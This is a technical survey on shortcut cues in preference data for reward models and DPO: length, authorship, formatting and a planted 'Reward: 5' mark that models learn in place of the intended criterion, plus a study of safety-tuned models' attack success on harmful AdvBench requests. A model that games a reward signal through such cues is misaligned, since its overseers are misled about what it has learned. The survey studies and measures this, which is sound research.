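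A two-feature example shows the size of the effect. In every training pair, the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 3 on a cue and by 0.5 on the intended criterion, so $d = (3, 0.5)$. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.01. Because every pair has the same $d$, every update points in the same direction, and the weights stay proportional to $(3, 0.5)$. The last column of the table gives the weight the criterion would have reached if the training pairs hadn't contained the cue.

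| Steps | Weight on cue | Weight on criterion | Training margin | Weight on criterion without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| about 1,650 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 5 | 2.7 |
| about 113,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 11.2 |

Accuracy is 100% after the first step. By step 1,650, the presence of the cue has cut the criterion's weight to a tenth of what it would have been, and by step 113,000 to less than a twentieth. At that point the model gives these margins on three kinds of new pairs:

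| New pairs | Difference (cue, criterion) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cue as in training | (3, 0.5) | 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 | 100% |
| No difference in the cue | (0, 0.5) | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 100%, but fragile |
| Cue reversed | (−3, 0.5) | −9 + 0.25 = −8.75 | 0% |

A random split contains only the first kind. The model still ranks every pair of the second kind correctly because it learned a little about the criterion, but the margin becomes negative if the rejected response leads on the cue by just 0.09. If the difference in the cue varies randomly from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy drops to 53%. The model ranks every cue-reversed pair incorrectly, with almost complete confidence.

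More training makes all three margins larger in the same proportion, so the accuracies don't change. IPO's squared loss wouldn't help either. If its updates also start from zero weights, they follow the same direction $(3, 0.5)$ and stop sooner, which limits the size of the weights but doesn't make the model use the right feature.

Counterexamples do change the direction. If the training set also contains cue-reversed pairs, with differences of $(-3, 0.5)$, the maximum-margin solution puts no weight on the cue. In theory, even one such pair is enough, because the solution depends on which pairs exist and not on how many of each there are. In practice, the number greatly affects how long training takes. If 1% of the pairs were reversed, gradient descent would need roughly 65,000 steps at the same learning rate to rank the reversed pairs correctly. Until then, the model would have 99% accuracy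 and rely mostly on the cue.

### Which cue a network adopts

The cue dominates the two-feature example because its difference is six times as large as the criterion's. Deep networks build their own features, so it is harder to predict which one will dominate. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues studied this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), using images in which several cues predicted the label equally well.

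One of Scimeca and colleagues' datasets consists of simple figures that vary in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training images these properties always varied together, so a network could score 100% by learning any one of them. To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on images that combined the properties in new ways. If the training set contained, say, large red squares and small blue triangles, the network's label for a small red triangle would show whether it had learned colour.

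All three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tested relied far more on colour than on any other property. Two relied on it almost completely, which left their accuracy on the other properties at 33%, the rate for guessing among three labels. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also learned some information about size, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally informative, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This order was stable across ten random initialisations. When the researchers left out the dominant cue, the networks switched to size for the shapes and gender for the faces.

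Their explanation is a simplicity bias. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple function. The networks' preferences matched estimates of how briefly each cue can be described. In the face experiment, the three labelled properties together didn't fully account for the networks' perfect scores on images like those in training, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled. Someone who checks a preference dataset for length and punctuation could miss a cue in the same way.

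These were small networks trained from scratch on images. A reward model usually starts as a language model that already represents a great deal about meaning, so it may learn honesty more easily than an untrained network learned age, though length and formatting are probably easier still.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply this idea to preferences in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They describe reward models that use spurious features, such as length or an agreeable tone, to widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses, and then fail on data where those features no longer go with the chosen response. Their method, PRISM, adds penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, including one for correlation between the reward and a list of suspected cues. They report higher accuracy on several datasets that differ from the training data. Developers must name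 the cues in advance. The method would also work poorly on a trivially separable dataset, because a reward based on the true criterion would usually correlate with the cue too and be penalized for it.

### What comparisons can recover

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the Bradley-Terry loss would lead to with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Their answer is especially simple when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources. If $p_+$ is the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $p_-$ is the distribution of rejected ones, the ideal score is

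$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

plus any term that depends on the prompt alone. In the invented honesty dataset, model A wrote every chosen response and model B every rejected one. The ideal reward for a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely A was to write it than B. A response that A would write a thousand times as often as B gets a reward of 6.9. Honesty affects the score only as one of the ways in which A's writing differs from B's. If B would never write what A writes, the ratio is infinite and there is again no finite best fit.

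Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can create this independence by generating responses from separate "good" and "bad" sources, and that the Bradley-Terry model is then correct for the data. This means that some score reproduces the preference probabilities exactly, but that score may still measure authorship. If developers instead produce the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may only approximate the preferences.

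With limited data, Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how accurate a learned score will be. One is the true margin, since pairs that are far apart in quality are easier to rank. The other is what they call connectivity, which compares how much two candidate scores disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test pairs:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

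$f$ and $g$ are any two scores the model could learn, $\Delta$ is the margin each assigns to a pair, and the infimum gives the worst case. A low value means two scores can look nearly identical in training and still differ widely on the test. The lower bound on accuracy subtracts a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the bound becomes useless as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

In the two-feature example, $\lambda$ is zero for a test set that mixes all three kinds of pairs. A score with weights $(3.08, 0)$, which uses only the cue, and a score with weights $(0, 18.5)$, which uses only the criterion, both give every training pair a margin of 9.25. On cue-reversed pairs, the first gives a margin of −9.25 and the second gives 9.25. No amount of training data of the same kind could show which score is right. When the test pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs, $\lambda$ is 1,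 so testing on a random split can't reveal the problem.

In experiments with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity was highest when they sampled rejected responses almost evenly, and it collapsed when nearly all of them were very bad or very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

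They then measured both quantities on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a linear reward model on the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They always tested on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with new labels from a strong reward model. Two of the training sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, focus more on safety. SHP consists of preferences between Reddit comments.

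| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Margin alone would have put SHP last, but it beat both safety datasets, possibly because its connectivity was higher. Four datasets are too few to establish much of a pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The absolute connectivity values are also hard to interpret. In theory, UltraFeedback should have a connectivity near 1 with its own test set, but the measured value is about 0.0009. Sampling error is a likely reason, because the measure depends on the worst direction among thousands of features. The margins may be misleading too. With 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, a linear model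 may be close to being able to separate even noisy labels, and its margins would then grow large whether or not it had learned anything useful.

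## How the making of pairs gives the answer away

Developers who need tens of thousands of preference pairs usually sample responses from language models and let a reward model or a simple rule pick the better one. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) classifies the common methods by where the responses come from and what labels them. These two choices also largely determine which cues end up in the dataset.

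### Three recipes and their cues

| Recipe | Example | Accuracy from recognising the source alone | Likely cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, ranked by a reward model | The best and worst of five responses from one model | 50% | The reward model's own tastes, such as length |
| Different sources, ranked by a reward model | One response each from Gemma and Mistral | About 70% in Huang and Goyal's data | The same tastes, plus the style of the source that usually wins |
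| Different sources, fixed label | Gemma always beats Mistral | 100% | Any habit that distinguishes the sources |

If one model writes both responses, authorship can't be a cue, but the reward model's bias can. Developers usually sample several responses and keep those with the highest and lowest scores. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to long answers, the chosen response will tend to be the longer one, and the model in training can learn to favour longer responses without learning anything about correctness.

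When the two responses in each pair come from different models, knowing which model wrote a response can partly predict the winner. Huang and Goyal sampled one response to each prompt from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, then used a reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the winner. About 70% of the winners came from Gemma, so a scorer that always chose the response in Gemma's style would be right on about 70% of pairs. Mistral's response won in the rest, and these counterexamples limit how much a scorer trained on the pairs learns to rely on style.

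When one source always supplies the preferred response, no pair contradicts the cues that identify that source. Labeling this way also takes the least work, because nobody has to judge individual pairs. Developers assume that the stronger model wrote the better response. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel's Orca pairs, which always label GPT-4's response as better than one from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Other versions label human text as better than a model's, or a response written under one system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the conversation) as better than one written under another. In the invented honesty dataset, the paired responses came from different models with different instructions, but changing the instructions to a single model would have been enough to create a cue. A model told to be candid in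 one case and pleasing in the other would probably also change its tone and its opening sentences, and those changes would predict every label.

Labels that always favor the same model's responses can also be wrong about quality. In Huang and Goyal's data, the reward model scored Mistral's response higher in about 30% of pairs, so always labeling Gemma's response as better contradicts the reward model on those pairs. A model trained on these fixed labels could score 100% on held-out pairs and still prefer the response with the lower reward score about 30% of the time.

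### Human text over the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) deliberately labels responses by their source. A human writes the chosen response, and the model generates the rejected response to the same prompt. As in the honesty example, the ideal score measures authorship, so training rewards the model for telling human text from its own.

Developers may reasonably want the model to imitate the human writers in every respect, in which case authorship is the intended criterion and not a cue. Even then, a preference accuracy of 100% shows that the model's earlier text was easy to tell from the human answers, and is no evidence that its new text is any better. If the model had fully succeeded, a new classifier trained to separate its text from the human answers would score 50%.

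Huang and Goyal tried the recipe on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used human solutions as the chosen responses and Llama-2-7B-Chat's solutions as the rejected ones, then trained that same model with DPO on 6,725 problems. Its accuracy on test problems fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it tended to write repetitive sentences full of nonsensical calculations. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's original ones, and the model produced more digits after training. This is one experiment with an old, small model, and Huang and Goyal acknowledge that SPIN has worked elsewhere, but the result shows that a model can copy a visible feature of human solutions while getting worse at solving the problems.

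### How early the difference appears

Many stylistic cues are visible in the first sentence of a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured how much of the signal in ordinary preference datasets comes that early. They cut every response to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of its tokens (words or pieces of words), trained reward models with two billion parameters on the shortened pairs, and tested them on RewardBench:

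| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Dropping the second half of every response barely hurt performance. In a separate test on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth. DPO gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 24.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, after training on full Skywork responses and 25.2% after training on half of each response. With a quarter of each response, it won 21.1%, about the same as before training.

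People wrote the SHP responses, so the pattern isn't just a result of language models writing from left to right. Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model, token by token. The two differed most at the start of a response and much less later.

The small overall gains from truncation probably mean little, because they combine large changes in opposite directions. With each Skywork response cut to half its length, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.2% on chat pairs and rose from 70.4% to 77.7% on reasoning pairs.

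An early signal can reflect a real difference in quality, as when a response refuses a dangerous request or gives the correct answer in its first line. Cutting responses in half also leaves length as a cue, since responses of 400 and 200 tokens become 200 and 100. Some of the surviving accuracy may therefore come from length and not from the opening words. Still, a reward model that does just as well without the second half of its training responses may have learned little about mistakes that appear late, such as a wrong final step in a proof. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on truncated responses may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from human values.

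### Safety training with GPT-4o's answers

The clearest example of separable pairs producing a bad model comes from Wang and colleagues. They took six open models of seven or eight billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and fine-tuned each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then they built preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset in seven ways, and trained each model with DPO on each set of pairs, using the same settings ($\beta = 0.1$, three epochs).

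To test safety, they gave every trained model 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses that got a 5, so lower is better:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average for six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response that people chose in the original dataset | Model's own | 64% | 57% |
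| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 55% |
| Best of six small models' responses | Worst of the same six | 26% | 28% |
| Best of eleven models' responses, including GPT-4o's | Worst of the same eleven | 30% | 22% |
| Original pair, labelled by people | Original pair, labelled by people | 27% | 26% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 14% |

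A reward model picked the best and worst responses. The first three rows use fixed labels and have the three highest averages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 56% with GPT-4o's responses and 16% with self-generated pairs, a gap far too large to be chance even with only 100 test requests. Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate on all six models, and Wang and colleagues found the same overall pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

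When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, as theory predicts when one feature ranks every pair. With self-generated pairs, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. The run with the lower loss produced the less safe model, so loss alone was a poor basis for choosing between them.

Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores were close to 1 for chosen responses and close to 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. On the self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped considerably. The researchers concluded that the highly separable pairs had let the models learn superficial differences between GPT-4o's writing and their own instead of safety.

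They also plotted the classifier's loss against attack success for all the models and datasets. Attack success was lowest at moderate separability. They interpret this to mean that models can learn shortcuts from very separable pairs, while pairs that are nearly impossible to separate may contain too little information about safety, or contradictory labels. But self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success on every model, so the plot can't show whether moderate separability or something else about those pairs was responsible.

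The ranking of the recipes also depends partly on how attack success is measured. A simpler measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the usual refusal phrases. By this measure, the eleven-model pool did better than self-generated pairs on five of the six models and equally well on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, because a response can be harmless without containing a standard refusal. The fixed-label recipes were the worst on average by both measures, but the advantage of self-generated pairs over a mixed pool is less certain.

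The choice of recipe hardly affected general abilities. Wang and colleagues built pairs from UltraFeedback prompts and tested the trained models on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Average scores for Llama-3.1-8B ranged only from 0.56 to 0.58 across the recipes, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.63 with all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to safety. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge a model already has, and a short DPO run may not change that much whether or not the pairs contain a cue. The averages also hide differences on individual benchmarks. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.37 on the knowledge test MMLU and 0.50 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, when trained with GPT-4o's responses, compared with 0.43 and 0.39 when trained on self-generated pairs.

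### Whether separability was the cause

Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial feature. They used the pairs that put the dataset's chosen response over the model's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51%, and removed one difference at a time:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Chosen and rejected responses matched in average length | 49% |
| Formatting leftovers removed, such as speaker names and list symbols | 60% |
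| Only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of these changes clearly helped. With 100 test requests, differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance, so even the rise to 60% may not be real. The length control matched only the averages, so length could still matter within individual pairs. Two authors also differ in so many ways that when one difference is removed, the model may use another. The controls make it unlikely that length, formatting or relevance alone explains the results, but they don't show whether the models relied on authorship.

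There are at least two other explanations. One is that the GPT-4o responses are off-policy, meaning they don't come from the model being trained. DPO may work less well when it has to raise the probability of text that the model would rarely write. This can't be the full explanation, because the original human-labelled pairs are also entirely off-policy, and they gave an attack success rate of only 27% on Llama-3.1-8B. But those pairs don't combine another model's text on the chosen side with the model's own text on the rejected side, and that combination may cause the problem.

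The other explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. The models had already had some safety training, so they probably refused some of the 10,000 prompts. A fixed label marks those refusals as rejected. If GPT-4o also refused, both responses were safe, and DPO lowered the probability of the model's own way of refusing. That could make a model less safe even if it learned no shortcut. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o recipe in which a reward model picks the winner, which would help to test this, but their table of safety results leaves it out. The table also leaves out the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made them less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

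Huang and Goyal varied these factors more separately, though for chat quality and not for safety. They trained small chat models on pairs built from UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts and measured how often each model beat a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with an adjustment for length:

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6% | 16.1% |
| Both responses from the model in training | 22.4% | 27.0% |
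| Both responses from Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 23.0% |
| One from a stronger model and one from Mistral-7B, reward model picks the winner | 14.1% | 22.4% |
| The same pairs, but the stronger model always wins | 13.3% | 16.8% |

The stronger model was Gemma-2-9B in the first column and Llama-3-8B in the second. Switching from the model's own responses to Mistral's lowered the score by 7 points in one case and 4 in the other, even though all the pairs came from a single source. Off-policy data therefore seems to matter on its own, but it isn't always worse. A third model, Llama-3.2-1B, did slightly better with responses from Gemma-2-9B than with its own.

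When a reward model chose the winner, mixing two sources made little further difference. Even the small drop in the table may come from how Huang and Goyal selected the pairs, because the single-source rows use the best and worst of five responses while the mixed row uses one response from each model. When they picked the widest-margin pair from several responses per model, the mixed recipe reached 16.2% and 24.4%, better than Mistral's responses alone.

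The last two rows contain the same responses and differ only in the labels. Gemma-2B-IT's win rate was more than 5 points lower with the fixed label. Llama-2-7B-Chat's length-adjusted win rate was less than 1 point lower, but its unadjusted win rate fell to 9.0%, below the 10.4% it had before DPO.

This comparison doesn't separate two problems with the fixed label, which makes authorship a perfect cue and also contradicts the reward model on many pairs. Huang and Goyal's inspection of the outputs suggests that the cue played a part. After training on the fixed labels, Llama-2-7B-Chat used far more emojis. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others were markers for bold text and bullet points. Many of these tokens were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

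They also had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. A difference counted as desired if it concerned something like correctness or helpfulness and favoured the chosen response. In the training pairs, 39.9% of the differences were desired under the reward model's labels and 36.3% under the fixed label. When GPT-4o mini compared Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses before and after training, the shares were 28.7% with the reward model's labels and 18.8% with the fixed label, so the gap grew from 3.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

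From these results, Huang and Goyal developed a score for individual pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin that gives their paper its name:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's margin for the pair, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores well if the reward margin is large and the responses otherwise differ little. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average $p_\Delta$ was 32 when both responses came from the model itself and 226 when they came from Gemma and Mistral.

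Across the datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, slightly more strongly than any of its three parts did. The correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. Picking pairs by DCRM instead of by margin alone raised the mixed recipe's score from 16.2% to 16.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 24.4% to 26.1% for Gemma-2B-IT. However, DCRM treats any difference that the reward model scores highly as a desired one. If the reward model scores confident language too highly, a pair that differs only in confidence will get a high DCRM.

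### A planted cue with correct labels

Wrong labels and off-policy text are hard to rule out with ordinary responses. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, largely avoided both problems by planting a cue in multiple-choice questions. They wrote "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to each of the others. All the labels were correct, and each response was just a letter. The cue was in the prompt, not the responses, as a quality score might be if developers forgot to remove it from their data.

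Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the correct letter directly. When they moved the "Reward: 5" mark to a wrong option, models from three families picked that option on 97% to 100% of commonsense questions. When they removed the marks, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the models' dependence on the marks. The meaning of the word hardly mattered in training, since the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward".

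Jia and Wu then trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 of these questions, with the correct letter as the chosen response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. They used three values of $\beta$, with three random seeds for each. They kept training logs for two of the seeds. For both, at every $\beta$, the model's implicit reward ranked 100% of recent training pairs correctly at the end of training.

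Testing the DPO models was harder, because they began their answers with reasoning and the eight-token limit cut them off before they named an option. Jia and Wu therefore checked which option letter the model scored highest as the next token. On 300 new questions, they measured how often this was a particular wrong option, with and without the mark on it:

| $\beta$ | Mark on the wrong option | No marks |
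|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The last row doesn't show whether a large $\beta$ protects a model from the cue. At $\beta = 0.5$, the letter A scored highest on all 300 questions, wherever the mark was. The wrong option that Jia and Wu had picked was A on 52 of the 300 questions (17.3%). This measure can't detect whether the model followed the cue in a finished answer.

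The measure also has a milder problem at $\beta = 0.1$, where option A scored highest on about three quarters of the unmarked questions. The model still favoured the marked option 52% to 58% of the time when questions with A as the marked wrong option were excluded, so most of the effect at that setting is real. It is unknown how much $\beta$ itself reduces the dependence.

DPO may have strengthened an existing dependence on the marks instead of creating a new one. The untrained Qwen3-8B offers no baseline because it also scored A highest on every question. But when Jia and Wu fine-tuned the same model on general instructions without any marks, it followed a misleading mark in 59.7% of its written answers.

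The supervised experiments also show that a cue's reliability in training strongly affects how often models follow it. On science questions, models followed a misleading mark 5.3% of the time if the mark had been right in half the training examples, and 94.6% of the time if it had always been right. On mathematics questions, the rate was halfway through its rise when the mark had been right in roughly 86% to 94% of training examples. If preference pairs behave similarly, which nobody has tested here, a source that wins 70% of comparisons would be a much weaker cue than one that wins all of them.

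### Pair building in two recent models

Two model reports from 2026 describe recipes that keep both responses close to what the model would write anyway. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching a 1.9-billion-parameter model to refuse unsafe requests. In the first, the chosen response was a refusal from a human-written collection, and the rejected response was the model's usual answer. In the second, a system prompt told the model to refuse, and its own refusal became the chosen response.

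Li and colleagues adopted refusals generated by the model itself because the human-written ones were text the model was unlikely to produce, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. They support this with an example rather than refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. In the example, the human-written refusal is a polite formula that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal mentions computer viruses, which the request was about.

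In the self-generated pairs, the response written under one system prompt is still always chosen over the response written under the other. If every chosen response is a refusal and every rejected response is an answer, a model that always prefers refusals will rank every pair correctly. Developers can't tell from high accuracy on these pairs whether the model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. To test that, they also need pairs with harmless requests, where the refusal is the rejected response.

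In *LLM-jp-4*, a paper on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used the same-source recipe instead. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the model they were about to train. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

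Liu and colleagues kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. For safety pairs, the best response had to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst. They also discarded any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

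Because one model wrote both responses, authorship can't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one, but a bias in gpt-oss-120b's choices can still leave a cue. The length rule limits how much longer one response can be, but not which of the two is longer. If the judge favoured longer responses, the chosen response could be 40% longer in every pair, and every pair would still pass the filter. To remove length as a cue, developers would also have to ensure that the shorter response is chosen about as often as the longer one.

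## Easy pairs, hard pairs and what each teaches

Liu and colleagues used a score filter to remove pairs whose two responses are about equally good, which leaves pairs that are easier to rank. Other teams train only on the hardest pairs. Researchers use "difficult" to mean several things, which partly explains how both approaches have produced better models.

### Three reasons for a low margin

Suppose people had labelled the honesty dataset, and candid responses were usually longer because they listed a plan's problems. The trained reward model might still give some pairs a low or negative margin. In one pair, both responses are candid and one mentions a single extra flaw, so the quality gap is small. In a second, the annotator enjoyed the compliments and picked the flattering response, so the label is doubtful. In a third, the label is right and the gap in honesty is wide, but the pair is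 cue-reversed because the candid response is two blunt sentences and the flattering one fills a page. The hard level of the benchmark RM-Bench is similar, since the wrong answer there has the more elaborate style.

A developer may want to drop mislabelled pairs. Dropping cue-reversed pairs is a mistake, because they are the only evidence in the dataset against the cue. The common measures of difficulty don't separate the two well:

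| Measure | Small quality gap | Doubtful label | Cue-reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap: the margin under a separate reward model | Near zero | Often negative, but never if the same model made the labels | Low only if that reward model relies on the cue too |
| Implicit reward gap: the margin under a DPO model | Near zero | Often negative | Low or negative if the DPO model has learned the cue |
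| Annotator agreement or stated strength | Low | Low if votes are split, high if annotators share a mistake | High, unless people follow the cue themselves |
| Confidence and variability: the mean and spread of a pair's margin during training | Mean near zero | Low or negative mean, large spread if the model later memorises the label | Low or negative mean |

Annotator agreement is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on a trained model, so it is useful alongside the others. If four annotators all chose a response and the model gives the pair a strongly negative margin, the cause is more likely to be a cue than a bad label.

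Some human signals are more informative than others. Kaufmann and colleagues compared three on the same dataset. Agreement among four annotators gave the 3.0-point gain on RewardBench 2 described earlier. The annotators' own labels of "clear" or "slight" preference gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time, which tends to be shorter for strong preferences, didn't help. The annotators also had to fill in ratings and justifications, which may have hidden any difference in how long the choice itself took.

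### Length and the easy pairs of 2023

The last row of the table comes from dataset cartography, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, adapted it to reward models. They recorded each training pair's margin $m_i^{(e)}$ after every epoch $e$, left out the noisy first epoch, and defined the model's confidence on the pair as the average of the rest:

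$$\bar m_i = \frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{e=2}^{E} m_i^{(e)}$$

Variability is the spread of the same numbers. The models were based on Llama-7B, and the data came from WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical questions), and RLCD (synthetic dialogues in which one response came from a prompt asking for unhelpful text).

A rule that always picks the longer response is right on only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, but when Singhal and colleagues sorted the pairs by the models' confidence, the rule's accuracy rose steadily with it. Most pairs had confidence near zero, meaning that the models had learned little about them. The "easy" pairs, where confidence was high, were mostly ones in which the longer response won. Many of the "hardest" were pairs that the models got confidently wrong, nearly always by favouring a longer response that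 the label rejected.

When Singhal and colleagues removed the easy pairs and retrained on roughly the half of the data with low confidence, accuracy fell on all three datasets, from 70% to 59.5% on Stack. The correlation between reward and length fell only slightly on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.67. Some loss of accuracy is expected when a model relies less on a cue that also works on the held-out pairs, so the drop doesn't prove that the remaining pairs taught it less about quality. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD.

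These models were small by current standards and trained on noisy data, and a newer reward model may learn better features from the same pairs. The result is still a reason to check what easy pairs have in common before selecting for them.

### Keeping the easy half

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) argues that developers should discard the hardest pairs because they are too hard for the model to learn. It measures difficulty by the learned step, the point in training after which a held-out pair's margin stays above 0.4 (a Bradley-Terry probability of 60%). Across 40 runs (four models, each trained on ten random subsets), 300 test pairs were learned in much the same order.

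Gao and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that some pairs are inherently difficult, but a shared cue would produce it too. If length is easy for every model to detect, they will all be late to learn the pairs in which the shorter response wins.

Because the learned step is expensive to compute, they use validation loss in its place. They train a DPO model on half the data, measure its loss on each pair in the other half, and repeat this with new splits until every pair has three measurements. The average loss correlates at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step. They then train on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2:

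| Training pairs | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Deleting data produced large gains, but the models also seem to have picked up the length cue. Both score higher after the adjustment for length than before it when trained on all the pairs, but lower when trained on the easy half, which suggests that their responses became longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses and suspect a bias in the data. The pattern that Singhal and colleagues found would explain the longer responses, since keeping only the easy pairs would remove many of the pairs in which a shorter response wins. Length can't easily account for the whole improvement, because the length-controlled scores also rose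 by 12 and 7 points.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the discarded pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, but performance still dropped. This rules out that nearly all the hard labels were wrong, but half of them could have been, because reversing them all would then fix one half and spoil the other. A better test used a reward model to decide which labels to reverse, and this raised the length-controlled scores by less than a point. Label noise is therefore probably not the main problem. Cue-reversed pairs could still be, since their labels are right and reversing them would only do harm.

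The claim about capacity has some direct support. When Gao and colleagues added pairs in order of difficulty, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with 64% of the data and a 14-billion-parameter one with 81%. Larger models may be better at learning small differences in quality, and may also be better at learning the criterion when a cue favors the rejected response.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

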